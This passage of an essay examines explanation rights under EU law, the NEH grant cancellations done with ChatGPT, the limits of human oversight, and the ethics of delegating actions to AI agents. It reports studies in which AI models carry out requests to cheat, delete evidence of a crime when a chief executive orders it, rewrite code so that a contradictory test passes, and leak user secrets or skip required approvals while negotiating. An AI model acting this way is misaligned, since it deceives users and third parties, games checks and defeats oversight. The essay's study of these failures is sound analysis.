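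The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to see which of her personal data it used and how, and it can help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

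A company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes closed proceedings in which a regulator or court sees the disputed information and decides how much the customer should get.

A useful explanation from the benefits office might be: "We counted a monthly income of €1,720. The limit is €1,500. Without the one-off payment in June, your income would have been €1,480, and we would have approved the application." The applicant can then see what to contest, which she could not do if the office said only that it had considered her income, household and employment history.

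Such explanations are harder to produce when a language model made the assessment, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. The office can check a stated reason by changing the relevant fact in a copy of the file and rerunning the agent, several times if its answers vary. If the explanation cites the June payment but removing that payment never changes the recommendation, the explanation is wrong. This check takes more work than asking the agent for its reasons, but it tests the explanation the applicant will rely on.

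### The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, and deciding whether someone qualifies for public benefits. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
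| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority; notice to the people affected; logs kept for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

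Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the Article 86 right to an explanation applies even when a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. An office therefore can't avoid Article 86 by having an official sign the decision. The right is limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

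Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14 and 26. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

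According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from August 2, 2026. These seem to include Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether an applicant can already demand an explanation under the Act or has to wait until December 2027.

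The duties are better suited to a system that produces one score than to an agent that takes many small steps. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An office could argue that an agent that only gathers documents is preparatory, but a missing document can decide the outcome if the official reads only what the agent gathered. The SCHUFA judgment suggests judging a step by its effect, not its label, although the court was interpreting a different law.

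An office that deploys an agent has to keep only the logs under its control, but the agent may collect evidence from a tax database, an employer's website and another company's document reader. If the document reader drops a page, the office's log may show only that the agent received a file. The office should require these suppliers by contract to keep matching records.

Oversight also depends on what happened in earlier steps. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 200 applications, and 20 of these recommendations are wrong. In ten of them it misread a document in the file, and in the other ten it never retrieved the document that would have proved the claim. If the official reviewing them catches half of the misreadings but can't tell that the other documents are missing, she stops five wrong refusals and signs the other 15. Training her to resist over-reliance on the agent could help with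 the misread documents, but to find the missing ones she needs a list of what the agent looked for and failed to get.

### How ChatGPT labelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the American government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and education. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

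Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated how closely each grant awarded since January 2021 was connected to subjects named in the president's executive orders, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They used the ratings high, medium, low and "N/A". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting unit, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before.

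Fox used ChatGPT to find further grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer of under 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

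The wording made a yes likely, because almost any project about people relates to diversity in some way, and ChatGPT had no option to answer that the description was unclear. It answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts, and a whaling museum whose description used the word "inclusive".

Fox put the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. The lists went to Michael McDonald, the acting head of NEH, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On April 1 he objected that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the reason showed no link to DEI, but he added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent out the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The standard letter cited new priorities and other general grounds without identifying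 a problem with the particular project.

The court found no evidence that either man had meaningfully checked ChatGPT's reasons. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for labelling it DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but in his testimony he defended several of them, including one about a film on Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. A more careful review by Fox would have led to the same result for those grants.

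It is harder to judge how many cancellations resulted from ChatGPT's answers. About 1,477 grants were on the lists to cancel, and only about 40 awarded under the previous administration survived, so roughly 97% were to be cancelled. With so few exceptions, the labels were probably used more to justify the cancellations than to choose which grants to cancel. The court nevertheless found that 1,057 grants had been identified as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason.

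On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful. Congress had given NEH's head the power over its grants, so DOGE had no authority to cancel them. She ruled that the cancellations also violated free speech by penalising viewpoints, and equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex as grounds. She wrote that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, but that this was not what had happened. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

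The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government, as the user, therefore couldn't shift responsibility to the tool. In the European case, the company that made the score couldn't shift responsibility to the lender that used it. The two rulings are compatible, because more than one party can be answerable for the same decision.

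The judgment didn't depend on any law specific to AI. The cancellations would have been just as unlawful if a person had written the reasons, and a more accurate model would not have given DOGE the authority it lacked.

But the court could not have established this without the records. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon found that they contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and in December 2025 ordered the government to add the missing material. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the evidence eventually included the spreadsheets with Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers.

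That order came more than eight months after the cancellations. An office that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could have deleted such material by then. The grant recipients sued within weeks, and a lawsuit normally obliges the other side to preserve evidence. But someone who doesn't know AI was involved may take longer to see a reason to sue. Institutions should keep the logs at least until the deadline for appeals has passed and they have resolved every appeal.

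### Does human oversight work?

Many governments respond to such risks by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume people can do it, they legitimize flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start.

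The NEH case fits the second flaw closely. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf", because it made the cancellations look like the work of the official with the legal power to make them. The first flaw fits less well, because McDonald recognised that some of the reasons made no sense, even without knowing where they came from. He lacked control over the result, and the two men who had it did no meaningful checking. Article 26 of the AI Act is right to require that overseers have authority as well as competence.

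Defenders of human oversight can reply that most offices have never seriously tried it, which would mean training reviewers, giving them enough time and measuring how well they do. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). An official with 200 hours for 1,000 applications has 12 minutes for each. If the agent can approve the 800 clear cases by itself, she has an hour for each of the 200 it would refuse. She would still need some of that time to check a sample of the approvals, because mistaken ones cost public money.

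The experiments on what reviewers see partly support this reply. People who saw more information stopped more unsafe requests, but a clearer display could also make them more confident in the errors they missed. None of the participants was an official deciding a real person's case. Officials know their field better and may feel more responsible, but they face heavier workloads and pressure from superiors, as McDonald did.

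Measuring reviewers is the most promising part of the reply, provided the office measures whether they catch errors. Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions instead measures how often physicians agree with the AI, so a reviewer who approves everything by habit would get a perfect score. An office could plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches, while making sure that no planted file leads to a real decision.

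Such a test needs a fair number of files. If officials catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. The office should decide before the test what rate it requires and what it will do if the officials fall short. Otherwise it can easily respond to a poor result by ordering more training while it keeps using the agent as before. Green is right to demand evidence before adoption, at least for decisions that can take away someone's home or income.

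### From the file to the appeal

An institution's decision consists of several steps, and the agent doesn't need the same freedom in each:

| Step | What the agent may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the file | Search approved sources with read-only access | Let the applicant see the list of documents and add to it |
| Summarise | Write a summary with links to the pages | Read the original passages on the decisive points |
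| Recommend | Propose a result, including "not enough information" | Form a view before seeing a proposed refusal |
| Decide | Approve clear cases under fixed rules | Make every refusal, reduction and cancellation |
| Notify | Draft the letter and send it after confirmation | Check that the reasons are the real ones |
| Hear an appeal | Find documents and earlier decisions | Decide again, with the power to reverse |

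Collecting information seems to be the safest step, and a log is enough for most of it. But the office should show the applicant the list of what was collected before it decides, because she is often the only person who can tell that something is missing. This takes little effort and could have prevented some of the ten wrong refusals that the official had no way of detecting.

Summaries save the most time on long files, but the most damaging error is leaving out an exception. The official shouldn't have to reread the whole file, because that would cancel the time saved. She can use a fixed list of decisive points, such as income, residence and deadlines, to choose which pages to open. The office can also compare a random sample of summaries with the full files.

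An agent's recommendation influences the official more than a summary does, because agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. Hiding a proposed refusal until she has recorded her own view reduces this influence and gives the office a record of how often the agent changed her mind. This takes extra time, which is a reason to do it only for refusals. The agent must also be able to report that the file is incomplete, an answer that Fox's question to ChatGPT did not allow.

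The agent should not be able to refuse a request or grant less than the person asked for. The official who makes these decisions must have the legal power to do so and must be free to depart from the agent's recommendation without asking whoever runs the agent. For approvals, fixed rules are safer than the agent's general judgment and make it easier to check that the agent treats similar people alike.

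The notice needs confirmation because it can stop a payment or start the deadline for an appeal. It should state the AI's role, which facts decided the case, what would have changed the result and how to appeal. If the agent drafts the letter after the decision, it may produce reasons that sound better than the official's own. The official should therefore write down her main reason when she decides, so that the office can compare it with the draft.

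On appeal, a different person should read the original documents before the agent's summary, since the summary may contain the error. The independent external review of the patient's insurance claim is a good model.

Appeals help only those who make them. If five of the 15 people wrongly refused a benefit file appeals, and the reviewer corrects four of those refusals, 11 people still go without the benefit. When an appeal reveals that the agent misread a type of document or failed to retrieve it, the office should use its logs to find everyone else affected and reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask.

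## Handing over an action instead of taking advice

People are more willing to cheat through a machine than directly, especially if they don't have to tell it explicitly to cheat. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-roll task. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. A participant who reported the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, while one who reported every roll as a six earned 60.

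In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 2". Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

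| Who reports, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A program that follows explicit rules | About 75% |
| A program that learns from chosen examples | About 50% |
| A program with a broad goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

The researchers' explanation is that people want the money without having to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and overlook the lie, which isn't possible when writing a rule such as "if it shows 2, report 6". This can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules cheated too, which the researchers hadn't expected. The 15% depends partly on the design of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as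 honest, so random choices would have counted as honest 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, although random choices would raise those as well.

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. When 390 participants did this in a third study, they asked for some cheating in about 25% of their instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Some instructions were vague. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, asked for "the right thing" but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

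In this task, people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a fourth study, participants reported income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

Human and AI agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The best safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances", but someone would have to write such a sentence for every kind of task.

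### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with newer models. The November 2026 paper *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* still relies on the original results.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a related test on 16 models. Each model played an agent that monitored a company's internal messages. The messages showed that an employee had discovered fraud, gone to meet the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the agent to delete the employee's messages. The agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs.

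Four models never did so, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, so a model that won't hide a violent crime may still lie about a few cents. The instructions told the agents to obey the chief executive and protect profits, so the results don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

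Newer agents also cheat when nobody asks them to. *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Unlike obedience to a dishonest user, such cheating also affects people who delegate honestly.

A model's answers about what it should do are weak evidence of what it will do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. When it had to write code and one test contradicted the task, it rewrote its solution to pass that test in 103 of 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the dilemmas or the coding tasks. The two also differed in other ways, but a company that tests only a model's advice could easily miss this kind of failure.

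### What changes when the agent acts

Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the harms of AI-written text are limited because a person has to interpret the text and act on it. Suppose an AI drafts a patient's insurance appeal and writes that she has tried two other drugs. She knows she has tried only one, so she corrects the sentence. If an agent sends the letter directly, she has no chance to correct the error before it reaches the insurer.

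Like an approval prompt, this check protects her only to the extent that she is likely to notice a mistake. If she never notices mistakes, following bad advice does as much damage as letting the agent take the same action itself.

An action also commits the user towards other people. Under an old maxim of agency law, the law on people who act for others, whoever acts through another acts himself. If a buyer's representative agrees to a price within his authority, the buyer owes the money. The maxim protects the seller, who can't know everything the buyer told the representative.

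American law doesn't currently treat software as an agent in this sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an influential summary of agency law that calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The user may be worse off under this view. A buyer can escape a deal that a representative had neither actual nor apparent authority to make, but would find it harder to argue that a tool exceeded its authority.

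The third difference is that an agent's action can affect people who never agreed to anything, such as the buyer whom Muse sent to Robb's home. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the user's consent doesn't make such an action legitimate. Access to a shared calendar, for example, doesn't give an agent authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

However, people who act on advice also commit themselves and affect others. When they delegate, this can happen without their judging the particular step. The moral difference therefore lies mainly in that missing judgment, which makes it a matter of degree.

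### Responsibility for details nobody chose

The maxim determines who owes what to the other party, but not who deserves blame. If the agent makes up a second drug, the patient owes the insurer a correction even if she could not have foreseen the mistake.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes how it will behave, so the operator has control and takes responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns doesn't fit this division.

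One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's users didn't choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its program since the sale. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

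This gap is narrower than it first appears. Nobody may be to blame for that half hour, but someone decided to install a learning lift without a limit on waiting times. Similarly, a person who lets an agent send letters unread can predict that it will make some mistakes, even if she doesn't know which. She is responsible for taking that risk, and the company is responsible for what it told her about the risk and for the limits it built in. If both took reasonable care, a gap remains, and society can share the cost through insurance, as it does with other accidents.

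Matthias argues that if an expert had to check every result and take responsibility for it, nobody would need the machine. He gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. The same problem arises for a patient who delegates her appeal because she can't judge it herself.

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest, even if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

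Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. News reports blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

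An approval prompt can put a user in the same position. If an agent sends the wrong file, the company can point out that she clicked "approve", even if the prompt showed only a file name. People in Anthropic's test stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a company that relies on approval clicks can expect users to let most dangerous actions through.

Experiments suggest that people do judge this way, but not always. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), blame depended on the instruction. When one party explicitly told the other to hack bank accounts, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the instruction or carried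 it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they blamed whoever chose to hack, whether human or AI. A user who gives an agent a vague goal may therefore escape some blame, which would give users a reason to be vague, and vague goals went with the most cheating in the die-roll task.

### Three replies

The first reply is that advice people always follow is in effect action. The SCHUFA judgment applied this reasoning to credit scores. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how AI can weaken people's control over their own lives, likewise puts actions that don't express the user's values in one category, whether the AI takes them or the user takes them under its influence. Having the final say doesn't remove that influence either. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can change what people write and the opinions they express, even when they approve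 the final text.

This reply is right, and it means that some advice needs the same controls as action. It doesn't make delegation any safer. A person who follows advice by habit can still stop when something looks odd, but she can't do that once the agent has acted.

The second reply is that people have long delegated to secretaries and brokers. An employer doesn't choose every word of the letters a secretary sends, and few people consider this a moral problem. But human delegation isn't morally neutral. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people could choose who would divide money for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, and donations fell. The paper itself found that artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game where a group risks losing its money unless enough members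 contribute. The effect of delegation must therefore depend on the task and on how people give instructions.

Refusing to delegate can harm people who lack time, skill or health. Suppose a seriously ill patient has a 50% chance of finishing her appeal before the deadline. An agent would always finish on time, but would make a mistake that sinks the appeal in one case out of 20. If 40% of appeals filed on time and without such a mistake succeed, she has a 20% chance of winning without the agent and a 38% chance with it.

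In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. The researchers suggest making doing it yourself the default. That is reasonable for reporting die rolls, but a default that makes help harder to get would burden the ill patient.

### What a human agent has that software lacks

Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that may spend up to $500 on an item and finds it for $425 and $450. It buys at the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user stays under her limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach her legal duty of loyalty to the person she works for, but it is unclear whether the AI agent's maker has the same duty.

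Agents can also fail their users without any conflict of interest. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) negotiate for simulated users. In 48% of the agreements reached, the agent had breached at least one duty to its user, such as keeping the user's limit secret or getting a required approval. Depending on the model, agents revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The best commercial models may do better, but these results show that a completed deal is poor evidence that the agent served its user loyally.

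Human agents can also be liable for exceeding their authority. An agent who is authorised to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself. This gives him a reason to be careful and gives the injured party someone to claim from. *Governing AI Agents* points out that it is unclear how fines or social disapproval could work on software. The law could instead make the company that provides the AI agent pay, which would give the company a reason to prevent overspending.

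A human agent can refuse, too. A secretary who won't backdate a letter may lose her job, but her employer then has to find someone else or give up the plan. Many of the human agents in the die-roll task refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money. Some AI models also refuse, as Rivasseau's results show, but a dishonest employer can choose another model. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

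The long history of secretaries and brokers therefore supports delegation only where something replaces these protections. For a purchase, the replacements could include requiring the agent's maker to disclose its deals with sellers, enforcing a spending limit outside the agent, and having a company pay for overspending. The secretary's refusal is harder to replace, because the user who wants the dishonest letter has no reason to want a safeguard against it.

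### When confirmation restores the user's judgment

When an agent has to ask before each important step, its role is limited to giving advice only if the user can judge the step and actually does, because otherwise she isn't really making the decision.

A user can judge a step only if she has the relevant facts, understands them and can still say no. Her approval therefore adds little to a medical claim she can't assess. Shi and DiFranzo note that a prompt that appears after a payment or message has gone out records consent too late.

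It is harder to tell whether she did judge it, and her own impression is a poor guide. *To cheat or not to cheat?*, a study of university students, found that those who felt more in control of AI tended to depend on it more, while those who critically evaluated its output depended on it less. These associations don't show that checking reduces dependence, but they do show that feeling in control is different from exercising control.

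If a user would have approved an agent's step even if it had been wrong, the agent in effect acted alone, just as it does when an official would sign whatever it recommends. Responsibility then depends on why the user didn't judge the step. She shares the blame if the confirmation prompt showed the wrong recipient and she clicked without reading it. If the prompt hid the recipient, the company that designed it is mainly to blame, and using her click against her would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

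### Acts that have to be one's own

A better agent would remove many of these objections, but some acts no longer serve their purpose if an agent performs them, however well. One test is whether the recipient would have reason to complain after learning that an agent had acted alone. A landlord who receives the full rent on time would not, but a friend who receives a moving letter of condolence would, because she took it as a sign that someone had thought of her.

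| Act | What has to come from the person | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Recognition that she did wrong | Suggest words and deliver the message |
| Consent to surgery | An informed decision | Explain the risks and prepare questions |
| Promise to a friend | The intention to keep it | Check the calendar and send a reminder |
| Vote | The choice | Explain the ballot and find the polling place |
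| Paying a bill | Permission to pay | Make the payment |

The apology that Muse sent from Robb's account gave the buyer no evidence that Robb was sorry. A promise made in someone's name has a similar problem if she doesn't know about it, because she can't intend to keep it. Commercial promises are different. A customer who orders a keyboard mainly wants it to arrive, so a shop's agent can promise delivery on Tuesday if the shop commits to keeping that promise.

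Accurate prediction isn't enough to justify letting an agent consent or vote for someone. Suppose an agent could predict a patient's answer about surgery correctly 99 times in 100. Her right to decide would still matter, because it includes the right to give an answer nobody expected. Letting agents vote would also give great influence to the few companies that make them, even if each vote seemed to match the voter's views.

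One objection is that people can already appoint someone to make medical decisions or vote for them. These arrangements usually cover a particular circumstance, such as unconsciousness or absence, and name a human who can answer for the choice. They support exceptions for people who would otherwise have no say, but they don't show that everyone else can hand over the decision without harm.

The person still doesn't have to write every word herself. Someone who has trouble speaking after a stroke can have an agent write an apology, then read it and decide whether it expresses what she means. Confirmation works well here because she is the best judge of whether the words are true. It works less well if she approves 30 condolence letters in a minute, because she can't read them carefully that fast.

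Some acts are personal because the power to do them belongs to someone else. Another legal maxim holds that a person with delegated power can't delegate it further. The principle has exceptions, but it explains why a patient may hand over her own errands more freely than an official may hand over decisions about other people's benefits.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

People who deal with an AI agent need to know that it is one and whom it represents. Agency law has long let the other party hold a human agent personally to a deal if he hides the fact that he is acting for someone else. This remedy doesn't work against software, so someone who deals with an unidentified AI agent may have nobody to claim from.

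Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which raises prices for diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys. A restaurant may want to refuse these bots but accept an agent that books for a regular customer. It can tell them apart only if the agent identifies both itself and the customer.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI, or whom it acts for, can disadvantage the user. Someone who uses an agent to ask several clinics about an embarrassing illness may not want to give her name. The agent can respect her privacy by saying from the start that it is an AI but giving her name only when a clinic needs it, such as for a booking. A landlord might also ignore messages from agents, including one that writes for a tenant with a disability. That risk is harder to avoid, but it doesn't justify pretending to be human, because the landlord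 may rely on statements that no person has checked.

The duty to disclose AI use shouldn't cover every case. If the tenant has read a letter and decided to send it, she vouches for it, and the landlord loses little by not knowing who drafted it. If the agent writes and sends replies alone, each conversation should begin with a notice that an AI is writing and a way to reach the tenant. If the agent agrees to a date for repairs, the landlord can then confirm that she'll be home before sending a plumber.
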